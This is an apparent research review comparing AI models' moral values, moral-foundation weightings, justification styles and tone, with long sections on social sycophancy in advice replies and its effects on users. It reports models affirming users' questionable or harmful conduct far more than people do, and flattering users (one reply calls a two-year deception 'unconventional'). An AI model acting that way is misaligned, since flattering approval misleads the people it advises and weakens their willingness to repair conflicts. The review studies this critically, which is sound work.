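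The difference between people and models is smaller within a single dilemma. Entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, these averages are equivalent to even spreads over about ten values for people and seven for models. People seem to raise different values in different dilemmas, while models mostly repeat the same ones.

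The comparison probably exaggerates how narrow the models are. Dozens of commenters answered each dilemma, and any one of them might have a narrower range than a model. The models were also instructed to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and to be concise, which may have led them to use abstract words like "autonomy", while the commenters were chatting on a forum.

The models can draw on more values when prompted, so their narrow range seems to be a default and not a limit on what they can write. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values from people's comments on similar topics and told the models to consider them when judging. The share of the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The average difference from people's verdicts fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for a mix of all the models without such instructions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the instructions came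 from the same comments that served as the standard.

Two studies suggest that language models tend to have similar values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the value choices of ten leading models on 3,000 dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair, while correlations between pairs of people, from a group of 47, ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Totals over thousands of choices smooth out differences on single dilemmas, so two models could correlate at 0.99 and still choose differently in many of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) maps the value profiles of people and models together. The models sit close to one another at the edge of the human range, with the larger commercial ones near optimistic and open-minded people and the smaller open ones more scattered. The map reduces ten dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it shows which profiles are neighbours more reliably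 than how far apart they are.

### Moral foundations: one ranking, different weights

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), with liberty added later. In the United States, liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly.

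*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to compare nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. GPT-4o wrote 1,079 dilemmas for the study, each with six possible actions, one per foundation. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw in the company's software. The care option is to warn the users at once and help them secure their data, and the loyalty option is to fix the flaw quietly with the team. When the models had to pick one of the six actions, nearly all chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. The main exception was Llama 3 70B, which chose authority most often.

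Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He asked 21 models from six developers to rate the wrongness of acts from an existing survey of 116 short scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, but the weight they gave each moral foundation varied by developer. OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models from xAI and Meta rated harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as severely as people did, while other developers' models rated them barely wrong.

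The two results are compatible, because models can rank the foundations in the same order and still give them different weights. Suppose model A rates cruelty at 3.5 and disloyalty at 1, while model B rates them at 3.3 and 2. If forced to choose between preventing cruelty and staying loyal, both will prevent cruelty, so they will look identical. But a user who mentions joking with a competitor could get a mild reproach from B and none from A. Kirgis himself found that models and people ranked the foundations in roughly the same order. His main evidence for clusters is a plot along the directions in which the models differ most, which brings out even small differences.

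The format of the question also matters. Jotautaitė and colleagues found this when they presented the actions one at a time and asked whether the model would take each one.

| Model and format | Authority | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, picks one of six | 9% | 29% | 33% | 18% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude 3, picks one of six | 10% | 26% | 36% | 19% | 3% | 7% |
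| GPT-4o, accepts the action on its own | 76% | 91% | 68% | 77% | 44% | 83% |
| Claude 3, accepts the action on its own | 30% | 65% | 48% | 37% | 16% | 37% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 are nearly indistinguishable when they choose one of six actions. When they consider each action alone, GPT-4o accepts almost twice as many as Claude 3. Part of this difference may come from a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", which Huang found to vary between models, rather than from a difference in values.

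Jotautaitė and colleagues describe such shifts as inconsistency, which is too strong a word for the fall in sanctity from 83% to 7%, because a manager can approve of six sensible responses to a security flaw and still prefer one. The change in order is stronger evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4o accepted sanctity actions more often than fairness actions when it judged each action alone, but when it had to choose between the two, it chose fairness 62% of the time.

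The dilemmas may have favoured care and fairness. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o wrote convincing options for these more easily than for sanctity. Zhang and colleagues had ten newer models compare people by their past acts, most of which came from published psychology studies. Sanctity acts had the lowest average rating in all ten models, but authority acts had the highest in eight and loyalty acts in the other two. These averages depend on which acts represent each foundation, since a set with more heroic examples will score higher. Sanctity ranked low in both studies, which used very different material, so that result is better established than the lead of care and fairness.

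In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, all six models used more loyalty words when they predicted human behaviour. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini considered a witness who sees a best friend burgling a house. It wrote of harm, rights and justice when asked whether reporting the friend was right, but of loyalty and betrayal when asked whether people do report in such a case. When the models answered for themselves, their reasons resembled those they gave for what is right. They therefore recognise loyalty as a motive but give it little weight in their own verdicts.

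### Shared manner and moral vocabulary

Models also present their reasons in similar ways. Neuman and colleagues found that all eight of their models tended to open with disclaimers, such as that these dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that the model has no personal preferences, or that context could change the answer. The models named and compared several philosophical traditions, and often ended by asking what the user thought. The study doesn't report how often each model did these things, so it can't show whether some did them much more than others. Its questions may also have encouraged the disclaimers, since asking a model what it would do in a lifeboat gives it some reason to mention that it is not a person.

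The models made different choices despite their shared manner. Six of the eight refused to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, Mistral's model declined to choose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, as a later Gemini model did in Madur's survey. The models agreed more on their stated principles. When asked directly to rank five moral foundations, all eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last.

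Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, measured how elevated such justifications sound. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used a language model as a judge to place each answer on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment, through social approval and respect for law, to individual rights and universal principles. The judge placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people in the norms that the study cites, and every model's average fell between 5 and 6. The gap is still large if we allow for two limitations: the norms do not come from people answering the same prompts, and a language model may rate lofty wording too highly.

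The models used this lofty language to justify quite different decisions. In the dilemmas about a trolley, stolen food and a broken promise, nearly all of them chose to break a rule, while in one about a doctor telling the truth, nearly all chose to follow the rule. These choices suggest that the models were responding to the particular problem, even though the style of their justifications hardly changed. Kasat and colleagues infer from the uniform stages that they were not.

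### Does RLHF explain the vocabulary?

Kasat and colleagues also compared the words in the answers, giving most weight to words common in one answer and rare in the others. They report that models cluster by type of training rather than size, and that models trained with RLHF use a richer moral vocabulary than models specialised for coding. They conclude that RLHF is the main source of this vocabulary.

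Kasat and colleagues give weak evidence for that conclusion. Their list of models includes no base model, so they can't show what moral vocabulary was like before RLHF. Their contrast with coding models relies on the only one they name, Qwen3-30B Coder. Its sparse moral vocabulary could come from training on large amounts of code or from shorter answers, since coding models averaged 198 words per answer and general models averaged 241. They also cite lower stage scores for this model, but its average was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size. GPT-4o and the Llama models had some of the sparsest moral vocabularies despite being trained on human preferences. Across all 13 models, type of training had no statistically significant effect on stage (p = 0.065).

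A larger sample of finished models would not solve the problem, because models that differ in their RLHF usually differ in other ways too. A company that invests heavily in RLHF may also write more careful example answers for SFT, filter its web text differently and give its chatbot different standing instructions. If the example answers use words like "dignity" and "autonomy", the model may learn those words before RLHF begins.

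Kirgis considers SFT and RLHF plausible causes of the clusters he found, but he says that his data cannot show where in training the differences arise. Kasat and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their inference is correlational.

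## Studies of answers to people seeking advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually describe events they took part in, and they choose which facts to include. Many ask what to do next without asking whether they have done anything wrong. In a free-form answer, a chatbot may approve of their conduct, object to it, or give practical help that takes the conduct for granted. Researchers have paid most attention to approval, which they call social sycophancy when the chatbot affirms a user's actions or self-image more than the case warrants. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts her but still affirms her actions.

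### Approval by eleven models

For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice, nearly all from Reddit, each with a human answer (a highly rated comment or a professional columnist's reply).
- 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" whose top comment said the writer was at fault.
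- 6,560 single sentences from an advice forum in which the writer mentions something potentially harmful, such as cheating, heavy drinking or spying on someone.

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly approved of the user's action, explicitly disapproved, approved by implication or stayed neutral. Two people who labelled a sample with these four options chose the same one only 49% of the time. They agreed on 84% of replies when the choice was between explicit approval and explicit disapproval, so the team based its main measure on those two:

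endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals).

On the requests for advice, the models' average endorsement rate was 87%, compared with 39% for people, a difference of 48 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues describe this as 48% more affirmation (47% in their October 2025 preprint), but the models' rate is more than twice the human rate.

On the forum posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases when they had to choose between two labels, and their endorsement rate was 56% when they answered freely. The human rate is zero because the team chose posts whose top comment blamed the writer. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, asked 200 people about such posts. Even when a model had also blamed the writer, the participants cleared the writer 27% of the time. Using their judgement as the baseline would roughly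 halve the gap between models and humans on these posts. It would also lower the original study's headline figure of 49% more affirmation, which averages the gaps for advice requests and forum posts.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng's team accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect. People expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

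The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the replies. An appendix to Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives the counts needed to calculate how often each model openly approved or disapproved across all its replies.

| | Advice: approves | Advice: disapproves | Advice: endorsement rate | Harmful acts: approves | Harmful acts: disapproves | Harmful acts: endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
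| People | 12% | 19% | 39% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 2% | 94% | 17% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 2% | 94% | 13% | 6% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 91% | 15% | 7% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 3% | 91% | 18% | 12% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 3% | 91% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 91% | 4% | 3% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 25% | 3% | 90% | 9% | 13% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 5% | 79% | 8% | 19% | 29% |
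| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 80% | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 77% | 5% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 3% | 83% | 4% | 16% | 22% |

When replying to requests for advice, the models differ from people mainly in how seldom they disapprove. The average model openly approved in 25% of its replies and disapproved in 3%. If a model approved in only 12% of replies, as people did, but disapproved in 3%, its endorsement rate would still be about 80%.

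The models openly approved of the harmful acts in about 10% of replies, disapproved in 12% and did neither in the rest, so their average endorsement rate of 47% doesn't mean that they approved of nearly half the acts. This set has no human baseline, and a single sentence can leave out what a reader needs to judge an act. For example, "She begged me to tell her who it was, and so I did" may describe a betrayal or a kindness.

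The models were fairly alike on requests for advice, with endorsement rates from 77% to 94%, but on the harmful acts the rates ranged from 22% to 71%. The five models with the lowest rates on advice also had the lowest rates on harmful acts, so some models seem to be more approving in general. In one case, a user planned to make someone wait for a video call without explaining why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive and potentially hurtful, while GPT-5 said it was fine to set that boundary and offered ways to word it.

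A model can have a high endorsement rate because it rarely criticises as well as because it often approves. GPT-5's rate on harmful acts was more than twice Gemini's, yet it openly approved only half as often as Gemini did. GPT-5 took no explicit stance in 92% of its replies about these acts, while Gemini openly criticised more often than any other model. On requests for advice, GPT-5 took a stance more often than any other model, so how readily a model comments can depend a good deal on the prompt. The published averages don't show whether two models with similar rates approved of the same actions.

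### Open verdicts on request

Many of the advice seekers in Cheng's data wanted to know what to do next, but in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra studied requests for an outright verdict. They used GPT-4.1 Mini to write 690 messages modelled on 23 forum posts that had divided readers. The messages were about partners, colleagues and other people, and each included a question such as "Was I wrong?" None of the four models tested refused, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in most of its replies (about 65%). That figure may be somewhat high, because two people who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on what counts as a verdict (kappa 0.45), and Ayad and Mitra favoured the "explicit verdict" label when the two disagreed.

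Gemini referred to itself in the first person in 84% of replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in 12%, but Ayad and Mitra scored GPT-4.1 Mini's replies as the warmest of the four models' and Gemini's as the least warm. Gemini users were thus more likely to get a direct answer, but in a cooler tone. Four models are too few to tell whether more direct models are generally less warm.

Models' answers are more alike when users insist on a recommendation. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and told them to recommend one in their own words. The dilemmas concern empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotion, so only some are moral. Ten people also chose between the two actions in each dilemma. Even where the ten people split evenly, more than 91% of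 a model's repeated answers favoured the same action on average. Of ten models from different families, more than 83% took the same side on average.

A fairer baseline for the 83% is about 62% rather than 50%, because if ten people each tossed a coin, about 62% of them on average would get the more common result. The 83% is also higher than the chance that two models give matching advice. When ten models split eight to two, two picked at random match only 64% of the time. The models are still much more uniform than people with evenly divided opinions would be.

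The models sometimes agreed with each other but not with people. When at least eight of the ten people chose the same action, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of such cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues noticed that models tended to encourage users to express their emotions where people favoured staying composed.

### Why the same models criticise bad actions elsewhere

Cheng's results seem hard to reconcile with those of Henestrosa and colleagues, who found that four models corrected users in 90% of replies about manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour. Both studies tested GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-5 hardly ever approved of even the mild wrongs in Henestrosa's messages, yet it openly disapproved of only 3% of the harmful acts in Cheng's set.

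The prompts differ in how obvious they make the wrongdoing. Henestrosa and colleagues wrote messages in which the fault is easy to recognise, and ended each with a question for the model to address. Many of Peterson's prompts about bad actions also named the wrong directly, as in a plan to misinform a friend. People seldom describe their own conduct that way. One writer in Cheng's set considers an excuse: "I could say I sent the documents earlier". When Cheng and colleagues quoted this sentence in *Science*, they inserted "[lie and]" before "say", which makes the dishonesty obvious, but the models saw the sentence without those words. The writer did ask whether the excuse was a good idea, but most of the team's published examples from this set contain no question. In such cases the models may have detected a problem without mentioning it, as the models tested by Li and colleagues often did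 when a user told a story without asking for comment.

Experiments that vary only the user's framing partly support this explanation. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models affirmed users more when the users made statements than when they asked questions. Models also affirmed users more when the users expressed greater certainty or wrote in the first person. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations with different cues. A request for reassurance or a sign of distress often made the models more approving, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. When users asked for advice, the models' approval was generally high whatever the framing.

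The evidence on first-person accounts is mixed. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that chance could produce with so few cases. Isley and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. They compared the fault a model assigned when the writer told the story with the fault it assigned to the same person in a neutral third-person version. A post scored 1 if the first-person version received less blame, 0 if it received more, and ½ if the blame was the same. The average is therefore

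½ + ½ × (share of posts with less blame in the first person − share with more).

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not generally favour the person asking. They could still have favoured that person on some posts and the other side on others. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the share of posts where the first person received less blame was 12 percentage points higher than the share where the first person received more.

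A neutral retelling still contains only the facts the writer supplied. The writer's choice of facts could influence a model much more than a change from "I" to "she", but these experiments don't test it. Saying "I don't think I did anything wrong" probably matters less than the choice of facts, since self-justification slightly raised the share of verdicts against the narrator in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. To test the effect of that choice directly, researchers could have both people in a quarrel describe it separately, then compare the model's verdicts.

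Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026, which could continue beyond the first reply. A model judge found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are not comparable with Cheng's, because most of the conversations were about health, careers or money, and in many of them the user had presumably done nothing wrong.

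Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations where users pushed back against its answers and in 9% of those where they didn't. Judging by Anthropic's figures, pushback probably explains little of the high rate on relationships, though Anthropic gives it as one reason. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. If pushback raises the rate from 9% to 18% everywhere, the extra pushback adds about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9). Anthropic also mentions that users give Claude only one side of the story, which could account for more of the difference.

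### Engaging with a view without deferring to it

Isley and colleagues object that common measures of social sycophancy penalise sympathetic replies, even those that tell users they were wrong, such as "I can see why you felt shut out. Reading her messages was still a breach of trust." They examined four of the signs of sycophancy that researchers count: validating the user's feelings, using indirect language, accepting the user's framing, and sounding more positive than a human answer. Many of these features are also typical of conversational receptiveness, psychologists' term for showing a willingness to engage with views one doesn't share.

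To test the objection, the team had GPT-5.6 Terra reword forum comments that blamed the writer, making them more receptive without changing the verdict. The reworded comments scored much higher for social sycophancy, even though 98% of them still blamed the writer. Greater approval of the writer's conduct therefore can't explain the increase.

This is a strong objection to studies that treat validation or indirect language as sycophancy in itself. It is weaker against Cheng's endorsement rate, which counts explicit approval of an action, so a kindly worded "you were wrong" should count as disapproval. It would still matter there if the model judge sometimes misclassified sympathy as approval.

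Isley and colleagues also asked their 200 participants to compare original and reworded replies, all of which blamed the writer. On a seven-point scale of quality, rewording raised ratings of human comments by 1.5 points but ratings of models' replies by only 0.13. The models' originals were already much more receptive, which left less room for improvement. Participants who also blamed the writer liked the reworded human comments just as much, so sympathy for the writer doesn't explain the preference. But forum comments are often harsh, and some participants may have preferred basic politeness.

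Participants also thought the writer would be more likely to listen to the reworded replies. The study did not test whether real advice seekers would listen, or whether they would notice the criticism as easily when it was softened.

Asking a model for more warmth can change its verdict as well as its tone. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score on the first-person test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Both models had begun to favour the user. When the models instead wrote an answer first and then reworded it, keeping the same judgement, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. A model can therefore adopt a receptive tone without changing its verdict, at least when it reaches the verdict first.

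### Effects of approval and criticism on users

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how approval affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a forum post that GPT-4o had approved of and the top comment had condemned, then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an approving or disapproving version of GPT-4o. The table gives the effect of approval relative to disapproval on seven-point scales.

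| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

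Friendly wording made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends. It also did not matter whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply. The reply's verdict influenced their judgement much more than its tone did.

Participants also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they were about 13% more willing to use the approving assistant again. Approval may be hard to recognise as flattery. Participants rated both kinds of assistant as equally objective. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

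The study had no neutral assistant for comparison, so it cannot show whether approval made people more self-righteous or criticism made them more contrite. In the live chats, the team instructed the disapproving assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although they had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side could have a point. Given those instructions, it is unsurprising that people preferred the other assistant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

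In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build an affirming assistant and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Some of their studies also had a challenging assistant that questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming assistant did not lead users to blame the other party more than a conversation with the neutral one did, and it did not reduce their efforts to see that person's perspective.

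This suggests that criticism caused much of the effect in Cheng's experiments. The evidence is indirect, because blaming someone else differs from feeling in the right or refusing to apologise. The difference between approval and neutrality may be more relevant than Cheng's comparison to someone choosing between chatbots, since few chatbots condemn their users as consistently as her disapproving assistant did.

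Repeated use had small effects on how people saw their relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most held 12 conversations with one of the three assistants about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the rest used no assistant. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker among those who used the affirming assistant than among those who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Users of the affirming assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others and felt about equally understood by them.

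Users of the affirming assistant felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. They also felt more understood than either other group. Part of the difference between the affirming and neutral groups may arise because a second model call removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. Ordinary chatbots keep such language, so switching from one to an openly affirming assistant would probably make less difference.

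When 500 people briefly tried all three assistants without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Over 45% of participants preferred the neutral or the challenging assistant, so making every chatbot affirming would go against the preference of a large minority.

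## Comparisons of wording and tone across developers

When two companies' chatbots give the same advice, one may open with a compliment and use bold headings, while the other answers in two plain sentences. Researchers have measured such differences by scoring traits like politeness, counting words from lists, and calculating how similar whole answers are. Most of the prompts in this work are not about moral questions.

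### Claude, GPT and Gemini over about a year

Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Chatbot Arena prompts to ten models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released over about a year. They compared each reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. The table gives strength scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when a model shows a trait more than GPT-4o does. Each cell contains the Gemini judge's score, then the Claude judge's.

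| Model | Ethical considerations | Compliments | Politeness | Bold and italics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.04 / −0.05 | −0.07 / −0.08 | −0.22 / −0.24 | −0.42 / −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.02 / 0.02 | −0.10 / −0.21 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.05 / 0.02 | −0.23 / −0.37 | 0.32 / 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 / 0.04 | −0.01 / −0.01 | −0.15 / −0.36 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
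| GPT-5-Chat | −0.02 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.18 / −0.15 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.06 / −0.12 | −0.10 / −0.13 | −0.28 / −0.51 | −0.50 / −0.64 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.04 / −0.06 | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.23 / −0.57 | −0.43 / −0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.47 / −0.22 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.06 / 0.00 | −0.03 / 0.05 | −0.18 / −0.42 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.14 | −0.07 / −0.34 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

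The scores for ethical considerations lie between −0.12 and 0.12, and Findeis and colleagues describe the models as fairly similar on this trait. But strength scores understate differences in traits that few prompts bring out. In a larger set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, the Gemini judge found a difference in ethical comment in only 19% of pairs. If the share was the same here, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.11 means it gave more ethical comment than GPT-4o in about 79% of the pairs where the two differed, and GPT-5.1-Chat's score of −0.06 means it did so in about 34%. Someone who often asks about moral matters might well notice that gap. In PRISM, which contains conversations about controversial and value-laden topics, the judge found a difference in 48% of pairs, so prompts of that kind would test this trait better.

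The three companies' models have converged in how much they compliment users, mostly because Google's models changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users far more than GPT-4o did, but its successors largely stopped. GPT-5-Chat also complimented users more than GPT-4o did, though to a lesser degree than Gemini 2.5 Pro, until GPT-5.1-Chat replaced it. The Claude models never differed much from GPT-4o. The convergence is less complete by the Claude judge's scores, which still put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.14.

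A model can also score near zero despite differing from GPT-4o, because cases where it shows more of a trait cancel cases where it shows less. If the model compliments people on their poems and GPT-4o compliments them on their code, the model will score zero when the two kinds of prompt are equally common.

Formatting varies much more. Findeis and colleagues describe a divergence, but the evidence for it depends on the judge. By the Gemini judge's scores, the oldest models from the three companies (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) differ by up to 1.13 in their use of bold and italics, and the newest by up to 1.11. By the Claude judge's scores, the gap grew from 0.89 to 1.19. The companies are clearly far apart now, but they may have been almost as far apart a year earlier, though ranked in a different order.

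Both judges rate the newest model from each of the three companies as less polite and more casual than GPT-4o, so the lower politeness scores may reflect plainer wording more than rudeness.

Successive models from one company can differ as much as models from different companies. For each of 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues took the largest gap in scores between any two versions from the same developer. These gaps averaged 0.26 for the three newer ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though OpenAI's three releases were closer together in time. The wordiness score fell from 0.23 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.85 for GPT-5.1-Chat. A description of "GPT's tone" may therefore be out of date within months. The scores describe default behaviour, which users can change in some chatbots' settings.

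### Replies about relationships

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) used prompts much closer to moral commentary. He gave four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared each reply with the top-voted comment that met his minimum length and score. He scored the wording with word lists instead of a model judge. The leaving score measures how far the wording favours leaving a partner over staying.

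| | Top comment | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Leaving | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Therapeutic words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

All four models sounded more positive, more therapeutic and less certain than the top comments, and used words like "boundaries" and "healing" even on practical questions. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earns more, the top comment suggested dividing it according to income. One model advised honouring one's own boundaries around financial security while staying open to the partner's view.

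The models also differ a good deal from one another. GPT-4.1-nano used therapeutic words more than twice as often as DeepSeek V3.2. The gap between those two models (6.3 words per 1,000 tokens) is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and the human comments (2.3). In one post, a woman's boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his flat. Both models' responses identified inequality and control in the relationship. DeepSeek's ended with "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano's thanked her for her honesty, had seven numbered sections and ended by suggesting she might reconsider the relationship.

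Part of these differences could come from model size rather than the developers' choices about tone, since DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than Ministral 8B and probably larger than the other two. The word lists are also a rough measure. Two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies and nearly always agreed with each other about which reply was more certain or more therapeutic. Their agreement shows that readers notice the contrast between people and models, but it doesn't test whether the word lists rank the models correctly.

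Van Nuenen argues that the models recognise harm but hold back from telling people to act, however clear the case. His main evidence is a set of 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving. On these posts, the top comments had a leaving score of 0.87, and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. But every model's score was higher on these posts than on the full set, by 40% to 70%, and the top comments' score was 50% higher. So the models respond to clear cases in about the same proportion as the commenters, but from a lower starting level.

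The models' cautious tone is partly a default. On 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to answer as a forum commenter would. This closed 48% of the gap between models and people in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommending that the user leave. DeepSeek readily adopted the forum's bluntness, but GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. The instruction also pushed replies further towards validating feelings and away from telling users that they may act.

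The study cannot show whether the four models are unusually alike, because it uses only one human comment per post. Voters on this forum also favour blunt, confident advice, so the top comment is probably harsher than a friend would be. Four people chosen at random might have differed from it in the same direction as the models.

### Similar wording in open-ended answers

The best-known evidence that models from different companies sound alike comes from tasks such as writing a motto or a product description. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts adapted from real users' requests. Among 50 answers from one model to the same prompt, the average embedding similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A model's answers therefore tend to resemble each other more than they resemble another model's.

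Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The second phrase partly repeats the request, but the first is an advertising cliché that the models supplied themselves. Two Qwen models also wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth, but both models come from Alibaba, so this match is not evidence that different developers' models are alike.

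Schaeffer and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the shared prompt explains much of this similarity, but not all of it. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the 0.8 threshold even with a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average, which they interpret as strong convergence. If each model had a completely separate style, all 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would be represented if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the result for separate styles, though nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

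The lack of a human comparison matters most for the study's best-known example, the metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found that 90% compared time to a river. The two teams thus agree that the models strongly favour one idea. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, so human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are more uniform than people.

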